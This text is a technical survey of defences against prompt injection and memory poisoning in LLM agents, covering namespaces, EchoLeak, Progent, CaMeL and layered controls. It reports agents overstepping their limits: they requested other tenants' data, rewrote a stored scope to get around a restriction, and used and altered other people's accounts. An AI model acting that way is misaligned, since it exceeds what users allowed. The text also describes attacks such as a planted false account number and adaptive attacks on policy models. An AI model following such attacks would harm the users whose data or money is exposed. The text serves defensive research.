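Restricting the search beforehand also has drawbacks. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate namespaces lead to duplicated records, and their number grows quickly as permissions combine. Its example therefore uses separate namespaces only for the most sensitive material. For the rest, it filters on labels during the search, with a second filter afterwards as a backstop. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes further compromises, such as building extra indexes for common combinations of permissions.

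### Who chooses the namespaces

The allowed namespaces have to come from the user's authenticated session. If the search tool has a "namespace" argument, the model fills it in, and any text the model has read can influence its choice.

Checking that argument against the user's permissions isn't enough when the user has access to several namespaces. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, explain this with a hotel system in which some users manage many properties. An agent working on one hotel asks for another hotel's data, and the check passes because the user may see both. One successful injection can therefore reach

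⋃ records(h), for every hotel h the user may access

however narrow the user's actual task is.

Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. In one version, the tool accepted an argument naming the customer, or tenant, and checked it correctly. When given a plausible reason to look elsewhere, the agents requested data outside their task in 26 of 41 trials, and the tool supplied it all 26 times. When the researchers removed the argument and took the tenant from a verified credential, the agents could not express such a request. But in 12 of 56 trials, the agents got around the restriction by changing the scope, which the system had stored where they could write to it. The scope therefore needs to be cryptographically protected or stored where the agent can't edit it.

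Baig and colleagues aim to guarantee that an agent can access only what its user may access. A hotel manager with 40 properties would still need a credential limited to one property for a task about that property. Their design can also slow the database down. On production data, one way of checking records against a set of allowed tenants took 57 times as long, although rewriting the query fixed this wherever the database had a suitable index.

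Commercial memory services offer most of the necessary parts. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* describes namespaces, such as one for each user's preferences, with placeholders that the software fills in from the session. A separate access policy limits which namespaces each agent's role can reach, and the service refuses requests for any others. *Memory security best practices*, from the agent memory vendor Zep, tells developers to take the user's identifier from the authenticated application and to filter on the server. It warns that if filtering happens after the search, excluded records can use up the result limit and hide eligible ones. Both companies recommend keeping shared material in its own partition. Neither page reports any test against an attacker, so they don't show how well these controls work.

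AWS also suggests cryptographically signing sensitive records, which would reveal later alterations. But a false record that entered through the normal route would have a valid signature.

The restriction has to apply to every way of reading a record, not just to searches. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a live commercial memory service that some of them work on. The service kept different customers' records apart, but an agent could read a record outside its own scope if the record belonged to the same customer and the agent fetched it directly by its identifier. The company fixed the fault during the study. In the accounts department, a fault like this could let the assistant open a personnel file if it came across the file's identifier.

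### The reach of one planted record

Suppose a software company runs accounts assistants for 200 customers, and a fraudster gets one false record into the store. The record can reach only one customer's assistant if each customer has a separate namespace, but all 200 if they share one.

If each assistant that can reach the record has an independent 5% chance of retrieving it and acting on it, the expected number of affected customers is 0.05 with separate namespaces and 10 with a shared one. In the shared case, the chance that the record affects at least one customer is

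1 − 0.95²⁰⁰ > 99.99%

The fraudster could still reach all 200 customers by planting a record in each customer's namespace. Separate namespaces therefore help most when planting a record is difficult, and they add little to the fraudster's work if an email to each customer is enough.

Separate namespaces also limit what an affected assistant can leak, because it can't retrieve another customer's records. Separation matters even without an attacker. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 763 past logins from 99 simulated users into one store. For 84.7% of the apps an agent needed, the top five results included somebody else's credential. Across 54 ways of setting up the store and the search, that figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%, and only partitioning the store by user eliminated the problem.

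Retrieving the wrong credential seldom led to harm in ordinary conditions. One model used another person's account in at most 3 of 60 runs with either of two note styles, and another model never did so in 30. So and colleagues then created a harder case, in which the user's own credential was missing and the memory presented one belonging to someone else as the user's. Seven models used it in 80–94% of runs, and in up to 43% they changed something in the other person's account. Naming the owner in each note cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs, but naming the wrong owner brought much of it back. Partitioning is safer because it doesn't depend on the model reading the name correctly.

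Scoping does not stop the one affected assistant from obeying a planted record. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this point about access control in general. A user may be entitled to read a document that contains an attacker's instructions, and once the document is in the context, ordinary permission rules have little effect on how the model responds.

### What researchers have measured

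Few studies have measured retrieval across tenants, and nearly all used synthetic data. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, three imaginary departments shared a store of 300 documents, and users from one department searched for another department's documents. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), Sibo Liu simulated 10,000 histories of private and group conversations and checked whether the agent's context contained anything that someone present wasn't allowed to see. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) compared row-level filtering inside the database with a filter that ran after the search and had simulated bugs.

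| Study | What counts as a leak | Leaks without scoping in the search | Leaks with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arceo and Narsing | A search returns another department's text | 98–100% | 0% |
| Sibo Liu | The context contains a forbidden item | 82% | 0% |
| So and colleagues | The top five results include another user's credential | 84.7% | 0% |
| *Beyond Similarity Search* | A query returns another tenant's data | 0.2% | 0% |

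The zeros follow largely from the design, since a search that never considers a forbidden record can't return it. They mainly show that the code worked in those tests. The high figures also result partly from the test design, because Arceo and Narsing's users deliberately searched for documents they weren't allowed to see. *Beyond Similarity Search* reports a much lower figure because its weaker system had a filter that failed only occasionally.

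Prompt injection didn't change the result. Arceo and Narsing made 90 further attempts using injected instructions. Without the filter, 62–80% of them retrieved another department's text, but none did with the filter, because the database applies the same restriction regardless of the model's query.

Scoping can also improve ordinary retrieval. In Sibo Liu's tests, it raised recall in the top five results by 0.30 compared with an unrestricted search. The advantage grew as the store gained similar facts about other people, because scoping kept those facts from displacing the right ones.

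*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, another set of experiments with synthetic users. In these experiments, partitioning the store, filtering by owner and checking the owner of each returned record could each block the leak. A correctly implemented check after the search can therefore prevent leaks, even if it reduces recall.

Margalit and colleagues' study is the closest to a field measurement, but it covers only one service. None of these studies shows how often agents in ordinary companies retrieve another customer's records. Independent testing is also rare across the whole subject. Liu and colleagues had some concern about the evaluation's independence in 109 of the 118 papers they reviewed, nearly always because researchers had tested their own defences. Only 11 papers tested an attacker who could send several queries and learn from the responses.

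### Records in the wrong namespace

Restricting a search to one namespace protects the agent only if the records in that namespace are trustworthy. If the accounts assistant copies the fraudster's account number into its own notes, the false record will be in the namespace the assistant searches before the next payment. Scoping can't exclude that record, so the company has to rely on the write gate or the record's provenance to catch it.

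Shared collections have a similar weakness, because anyone who can edit one can affect everyone who searches it. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and they note that an insider could also tamper with a company's private database. A company can reduce the risk by letting many employees read the supplier records but very few change them.

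Sharing can also expose private work unintentionally. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent stores useful methods in a common knowledge base. The agent learns a new method from one member's experiments, then reveals the unpublished work when a colleague asks what the group is doing.

Software can move a record from a private namespace to a shared one by mistake. *Entity-Collision* (2026) documents one such bug in a memory system. When the software extracted a fact from one user's private record, it left the new record's owner blank, and the system let everyone read records without an owner. The developers found the bug before it exposed any outside user, and fixed it with one line of code that copied the owner from the original record. Ding and colleagues state the general rule that a write to shared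 memory may keep or narrow a record's scope but must never silently widen it.

That rule is harder to apply when a record has several sources. In Sibo Liu's design, each record lists the people who were present when the agent learned it, and it enters the context only if everyone in the current conversation is on that list. A summary that can't be split up lists only the people common to all its sources. If the agent's owner and Bob were present for one fact, and the owner and Alice for another, only the owner may see a summary of both.

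This approach loses less information than giving every user a sealed store. If Bob learned something in a group conversation, the agent can still use it in his private conversation, which a store sealed by conversation would prevent. But the lists record who heard a fact, not whether it is sensitive. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a test in which, based on survey answers, the same kind of fact is private for one user and not for another. The researchers plant such facts in ordinary-looking files and check whether they turn up in somebody else's memory.

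Incorrect labels undermine all of these designs. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which some defences remained vulnerable when 5–10% of the documents had randomly corrupted labels. In another study, a confidentiality filter's recall fell to 74.35% when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

### EchoLeak

The best-known case of an assistant with too wide a scope is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot discovered by Aim Labs, now part of Cato Networks. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that Copilot could search an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history. An outsider could obtain data from Copilot's context, including internal files it had fetched, by sending the employee one email, without the employee clicking on anything.

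Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft finalised a fix in May. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) rates the flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, note that the attack also evaded Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions.

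A separate namespace for each user would probably not have prevented EchoLeak. The email was in the employee's own mailbox, and the same assistant could also reach the files, which belonged to the same organisation. The scope would have had to depend on the task as well as the user. For example, an assistant can answer a question about the company's leave policy by searching internal documents, without searching outside email.

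Other tasks need both an outsider's text and an internal file, such as checking whether a supplier's invoice matches the contract. A namespace can't separate the two in that case, but a quarantined agent could read the invoice and pass on only the amounts and dates.

Paying the weekly invoices is easier to divide, because the assistant can search the inbox for invoices and look up account numbers only in the supplier records.

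## What the controls cover together

Suppose the company has installed every control described so far, and the fraudster emails the accounts assistant to say that Alder Paper has a new account, number 40718823. The email contains no instructions. The false number can lead to a fraudulent payment if the assistant uses it in the same session, or saves it in its notes and uses it next month.

### The false account number at each control

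1. The classifier filter lets the email through, because there is no instruction in it to recognise.
2. Isolation keeps the email's wording away from the privileged agent, which would stop most hidden orders. The quarantined agent still reports the account number, because the privileged agent asked for it.
3. The schema accepts only eight digits in the account field, and the fraudster's number has eight digits.
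4. The write gate acts only when the assistant tries to save the number. A consistency check can then hold the note for review if it contradicts an existing one.
5. The provenance label marks the saved number as outside text. This prevents a payment only if the software checks the label before paying.
6. Namespace-scoped retrieval confines next month's search to the supplier records, which the fraudster can't edit. It doesn't help if the assistant may also take account numbers from its own notes.

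The write gate and the namespace can't prevent a payment in the first session, because the account number goes straight from the quarantined agent's report to the payment tool. To prevent it, the company has to either leave the account field out of the schema, so that the software uses the supplier records instead, or check the number's source just before paying.

The table compares the controls. Its last row covers policies that permit or refuse each tool call.

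| Control | Path it narrows | What it cannot see | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier filter | Text entering the context | False facts, and attacks unlike its training data | False alarms that disrupt tasks | Strong: adaptive tests show that it helps but isn't enough alone |
| Isolation | Raw text reaching the agent that acts | False values in the fields the agent requests | Lost details and extra computation | Moderate: large reductions, but few adaptive tests |
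| Schema validation | Messages between components | Valid but false values | Poor results on tasks that need free text | Strong for form, which code enforces; moderate for attacks |
| Write gate | Records entering memory | Harm that depends on later requests or on several records | Lost legitimate records | Moderate: large benchmarks, mostly static |
| Provenance check | What a stored record may authorise | Wrong labels, and errors by trusted sources | Confirmations and delays | Fairly weak: small tests, with results that partly follow from the design |
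| Namespace-scoped retrieval | Records a search can return | Bad records in a permitted namespace | Duplicated records and less sharing | Strong against leaks between users; weak against attacks within a namespace |
| Policy on tool calls | Actions taking effect | Harmful actions that the task's permissions allow | Blocked tasks and requests for approval | Moderate: large reductions, but little independent adaptive testing |

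### Acting on untrusted facts

Keeping untrusted text away from decisions works only when the agent can do its job without that text. In the calendar example from FIDES, an email has to influence what the agent does. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in the area, because nobody has a principled account of which of them developers can secure. The usual answer is to ask the user for approval, but users can be deceived or stop reading what they approve.

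The system still needs a component to decide whether the action is authorised, and the model that read the email is a poor choice. Narisetty and colleagues liken the alternatives to a reference monitor, which J. P. Anderson described in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. For an agent, the monitor sits between the model and its tools and permits or refuses each call. Ordinary code makes the decision, so an email that manipulates the model doesn't automatically change what the monitor permits.

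### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a list of rules. A rule might allow payments of up to £5,000, or emails to one address. The monitor blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it.

Nobody could write a separate policy for every request by hand, so a language model does most of this work:

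1. Before the agent reads any outside text, the model writes a policy from the user's request and the list of tools.
2. Code checks each tool call against the policy.
3. After a tool returns a result, the model may propose a new policy.
4. A solver, which is a program that decides whether logical statements hold, compares the two policies.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the software applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

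A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval. An injection may mislead the model that proposes policies, but it can't silently give the agent new permissions.

In Shi and colleagues' static tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The software approved every policy expansion automatically in these tests, to simulate a careless user. The first policy without updates reduced attack success to 2.5%, and attack success fell to zero when a person reviewed the policies. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so the reviewer would have had fairly little to do.

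Progent did much worse on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks. Li and colleagues found that it reduced GPT-4o's benign utility from 53.33% to 6.67%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 51.67% to 25.00%. AgentDyn tasks involve 33 tools on average, compared with 20 in AgentDojo, and the policy model often failed to allow the tools the agent needed. Attack success was below 2% on every model in the main comparison, probably in part because the agents completed so few tasks.

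*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the more general criticism that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and that hostile tool results may lead to updates that loosen those policies. The solver addresses such loosening only if someone reviews the expansions. If they are approved automatically, as in Shi and colleagues' main test, an attacker who misleads the policy model can still gain permissions.

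The false bank account exposes a different weakness. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task requires, and paying invoices requires a payment tool. When the user asks the assistant to pay the week's invoices, the policy model has no account numbers yet, so it might allow payments to any account. After the assistant reads the fraudster's email, the model could restrict payments for Alder Paper to account 40718823. Because the new policy is narrower than the old one, the software would apply it without anyone's approval.

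Progent also supports fixed policies that the model can't override. The company could forbid payments to any account not in its supplier records, and the code would then block a payment to the fraudster's account however convincing the email was. This protection would depend on employees keeping the records accurate.

### CaMeL and its varying utility

CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) controls the agent's plan as well as its tool calls. A model turns the user's request into a program, which a special interpreter runs. As in FIDES, each value carries a tag that records its origin and who may read it, and the interpreter checks the arguments' tags before each tool call.

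For the accounts assistant, the program might find each invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. An instruction in the fraudster's email couldn't add a step. The false account number could still pass through the existing steps, but its tag would show that it came from an email, and a policy that accepts account numbers only from the supplier records would block the payment. Progent's rules check the value of an argument but not its origin, so they need a list of permitted accounts.

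CaMeL's reported task completion rates differ widely. Narisetty and colleagues cite its developers' figure of 77% on AgentDojo, while Wen and colleagues measured 29.97%.

| Test | Model | Undefended | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's developers, AgentDojo under attack | o3 | 84% | 77% |
| Wen and colleagues, AgentDojo under attack | GPT-4o-mini | 48.27% | 33.39% |
| Wen and colleagues, AgentDojo without attack | GPT-4o-mini | 63.54% | 29.97% |
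| Li and colleagues, AgentDyn without attack | GPT-4o | 53.33% | 0% |

Part of the gap comes from the models' general ability, since o3 also completed far more tasks without CaMeL. But CaMeL kept about 92% of o3's utility and only 69% of GPT-4o-mini's under attack, or 47% without an attack. The most likely reason is that the model has to write a working program before seeing any of the data, which is much harder for a small model than choosing one step at a time, and o3 is far better at programming. Wen and colleagues also ran the published code themselves and may have set it up differently. Nobody has run both models in the same set-up, so it's unknown how much each factor contributes.

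CaMeL scored zero on AgentDyn for a different reason. It follows a program fixed at the start, but every AgentDyn task requires replanning. It also scored zero with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a better model may not solve the problem. *DRIFT* (2025) also reports zero utility for CaMeL on AgentDyn, but this is weak confirmation because Li and some of the other AgentDyn researchers also developed DRIFT, a competing defence.

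For a predictable job such as the weekly invoice run, the 77% is probably the better guide if the company uses a strong model. CaMeL also needs about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Information can still leak through indirect channels, and CaMeL isn't designed to prevent attacks that only change what the agent tells the user.

### An independent adaptive test of Progent

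Narisetty and colleagues tested whether Progent holds up against an attacker who knows how it works. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They paired the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings with all the attacker's goals, and ran the test three times. They wrote the adaptive attack by hand and aimed it at the model that updates the policy.

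| AgentDojo setting | Attack success, undefended | Progent, static test | Progent, adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the static one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the changes they made to mislead the policy model also made the agent less likely to obey. The 2.6% may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. In banking, the setting closest to the accounts assistant, the success rate roughly doubled, but only from about four to eight successes in 216 runs.

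The agent resisted every workspace attack without Progent, so those results can't show whether Progent reduces attack success. Excluding them raises the averages to 38.7% undefended, 6.4% in the static test and 4.0% in the adaptive one.

The protection reduced average utility under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% in the static test and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. Utility did not fall on banking tasks, but it fell by about half on Slack and workspace tasks. A stronger policy model might do better, as GPT-4o did in Shi and colleagues' tests.

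Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of the evidence for defences outside the model, including CaMeL and FIDES, still comes from fixed attacks, as it once did for filters. Progent is among the exceptions. Its developers ran their own adaptive tests with GPT-4o, and the attacks succeeded about 0.5–4.2% of the time. But nobody has tested these systems against a common set of strong adaptive attacks.

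A fixed rule is plausibly harder to beat than a classifier, because the attacker has to achieve the goal with permitted calls or get the rule changed. Narisetty and colleagues tested only one small model with one attack template, which isn't enough to establish this. They also didn't test attacks that use only permitted actions, and they name this as the next study to run. One example of such an attack is sending an authorised payment to the wrong account.

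### Defences at four layers

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) compared defences placed at different points on the path from a planted document to a harmful action. In the first of four sessions, the agent retrieved the document and saved a harmful rule from it. Two unrelated sessions followed. In the fourth, the user asked for an email, and the attack succeeded if the agent sent it to the attacker.

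Leong ran six defences and an undefended agent on nine open models, with 40 attack runs for each combination. An equal number of runs without an attack brought the total to 5,040. The last column leaves out two models whose results changed when Leong repeated the tests.

| Layer | Defence | Attack success, nine models | Attack success, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 88.6% | 99.6% |
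| Input | Removing irrelevant text from the user's message | 88.9% | 100% |
| Input | Classifier on the user's message | 88.9% | 100% |
| Retrieval | Classifier on retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
| Retrieval | Small language model as judge | 88.9% | 100% |
| Instruction | Security rules in the developer's instructions | 77.8% | 100% |
| Tool | Removing the tool that reads saved memories | 11.1% | 0% |

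The two input defences checked only the user's message, so they could not catch the harmful text, which arrived in a document. The retrieval defences received the document but never flagged it. Their detectors were very weak (Leong had built the classifier from 60 examples, and the judge had only 1.5 billion parameters), and three leading models flagged the same text. This is evidence against those detectors rather than against checking documents at retrieval.

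Removing the memory tool stopped the attack unless the model found the same text elsewhere. In follow-up tests on Amazon's Bedrock service, three larger models searched the document store again and recovered the rule from the original document. Attacks succeeded in 39 of 40 runs with Mistral Large 3, 22 of 40 with gpt-oss-120b and 13 of 40 with GLM-5. With document search removed as well, no attacks succeeded in 905 runs with two OpenAI models, but Leong collected those runs before correcting a fault that had made attacks less likely to succeed. A company that deletes a poisoned note but leaves the email it came from searchable could have the same problem.

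Leong also tried keeping the memory tool but deleting from its output any email address the user hadn't just mentioned. This reduced attack success from 100% to zero on three models, though Leong expects an adaptive attacker could get around it. An equivalent rule for account numbers would stop the fraudster, but it would also block every payment for which the user hadn't typed the number.

A separate test of 29 hosted models in October 2026 shows how a harmful record can look harmless. GPT-5.4 saved the rule in all 40 runs but never sent the attacker anything when the user asked only for a draft. It did in all 20 runs where the user supplied the content and asked it to send the email. The first task hardly ever led the agent to send email, so evaluators who find an attack success rate of zero need to check that the agent had a real opportunity to do harm.

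The study has important limits. None of the six defences was a write gate, a schema or a namespace. Leong chose the nine models because they were vulnerable, and six of them belong to the Qwen family. The store held only three documents, so the agent nearly always retrieved the planted text. The 40 repetitions gave almost identical results, so the experiment is closer to nine observations per defence than 360.

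### Labels, forged claims and memory

Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, measured how one protection changes when another part of the context changes. The attacks arrived as messages from another agent. Han tested a weak label, which only identified the message's channel, and a strong one, which marked the message as untrusted and was backed by the developer's instructions. The 1,200 main trials covered three agent platforms and five Chinese models, and in half of them the attacker falsely claimed that the message came from the user.

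Han separates two outcomes that an attack success rate combines. A breach means the model didn't refuse the attack, and a penetration means private data left the system. The platform's own restrictions can stop a breach from becoming a penetration. The table gives the results without forged claims, with 100 trials per row.

| Platform | Label | Breach | Penetration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | None | 84% | 73% |
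| OpenClaw | Weak | 69% | 49% |
| OpenClaw | Strong | 28% | 18% |
| Claude Code | None | 74% | 68% |
| Claude Code | Weak | 42% | 32% |
| Claude Code | Strong | 13% | 2% |

Strong labels helped a great deal, but forged claims undid much of the benefit on some platforms. With the strong label in place, forged claims raised the breach rate from 13% to 52% on Claude Code and from 34% to 52% on Hermes, but made no clear difference on OpenClaw. These labels are ordinary text that the model has to interpret, unlike a provenance field that code checks.

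Memory had an even larger effect. In another 320 trials with one model, Han tested the effect of giving the agent a record of how a similar task had gone. The breach rate averaged 40.0% without a record, 6.2% when the record described a failure and 81.2% when it described a success. On Claude Code with the strong label and no forged claim, a record of success raised the breach rate from 10% to 80%. That comparison has only 20 trials on each side, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

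Han concludes that stacking defences doesn't necessarily work, because their effects depend on the rest of the context. The exact rates are less reliable than the direction of the results. When Han repeated an earlier test without labels on OpenClaw, the penetration rate had risen from 35% to 73%, possibly because of a change by the model providers. In a smaller test, with labelled and unlabelled trials on the same day, having no label was again worst.

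### Whether layers fail independently

Multiplying failure rates makes a stack of imperfect controls look very safe. If four controls each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, the share that gets past all four is

0.1⁴ = 0.01%

Now suppose that 5% of attacks rely on a false fact that none of the four can recognise. Each control still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the other attacks. If those other misses are independent, the combined share is

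0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁴ ≈ 5%

or about 500 times as much. The 5% is invented, but no combination can do better than the share of attacks that every control misses. A fifth control with the same blind spot wouldn't help. A comparison with the supplier records would, because it uses information the others don't have.

Han's figures allow a rough test of whether the label and the platform's restrictions failed independently. If they did, the same fraction of breaches should become penetrations with or without the label. On Claude Code, 92% of breaches became penetrations without a label and 15% did with the strong one. The failures clearly weren't independent, although in this case the combination did better than multiplying the separate failure rates would predict. The figures pool five models, so the label may have left breaches mostly on models where the restrictions were effective.

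The memory results are more worrying because they suggest that one control's failure can cause another to fail. If a write gate admits a record that a suspicious task went well, the label on the next message may lose most of its effect. Han didn't test a write gate, but the experiment used the kind of records a gate would have to screen.

Combining different controls can still help. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Progent lowered attack success against Claude Sonnet 4, which already resists most injections, from 6.8% to 0.5%. Progent let through 2.5% of the otherwise successful attacks on GPT-4o and about 7% of those on Sonnet 4, so Progent and the model's own resistance may block some of the same attacks, though the difference amounts to only a few test cases. A company would learn more by attacking its whole system than by multiplying rates from separate papers.

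### OWASP's recommendations

OWASP (2025) lists memory and context poisoning (ASI06) among the ten most critical risks for agentic applications in 2026. The list's launch post gives an attack on Google Gemini's memory as an example.

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by a co-lead of the entry, describes another case. Researchers at Cisco found that an ordinary task in Claude Code could plant text in the agent's memory and settings, where it influenced later work on other projects, even after a restart. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions. This limited the authority of a poisoned record even if the software could not recognise it. The co-lead calls this the right fix for that path and argues that stored context deserves the same scrutiny as credentials.

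PointGuard AI, which sells such protections, lists five defences on its page *OWASP ASI06*: checking the content of memory writes, separating memory by user and tenant, scoring provenance, letting unverified entries decay, and having a person review high-risk recalls. The first two correspond to write gates and namespaces. Provenance scoring is the least convincing of the five, given the side effects Karunanidhi found.

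Decay would help the accounts assistant only if unverified notes expired before the next invoice run, and many legitimate notes would expire with them. Human review at recall is more promising because the software can detect at that point that the assistant is trying to use the note for a payment, which a write gate can't detect when the note is saved. The reviewer would still have to call Alder Paper to verify the note.

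All five defences concern memory, so none would stop a payment in the session in which the assistant first reads the email.
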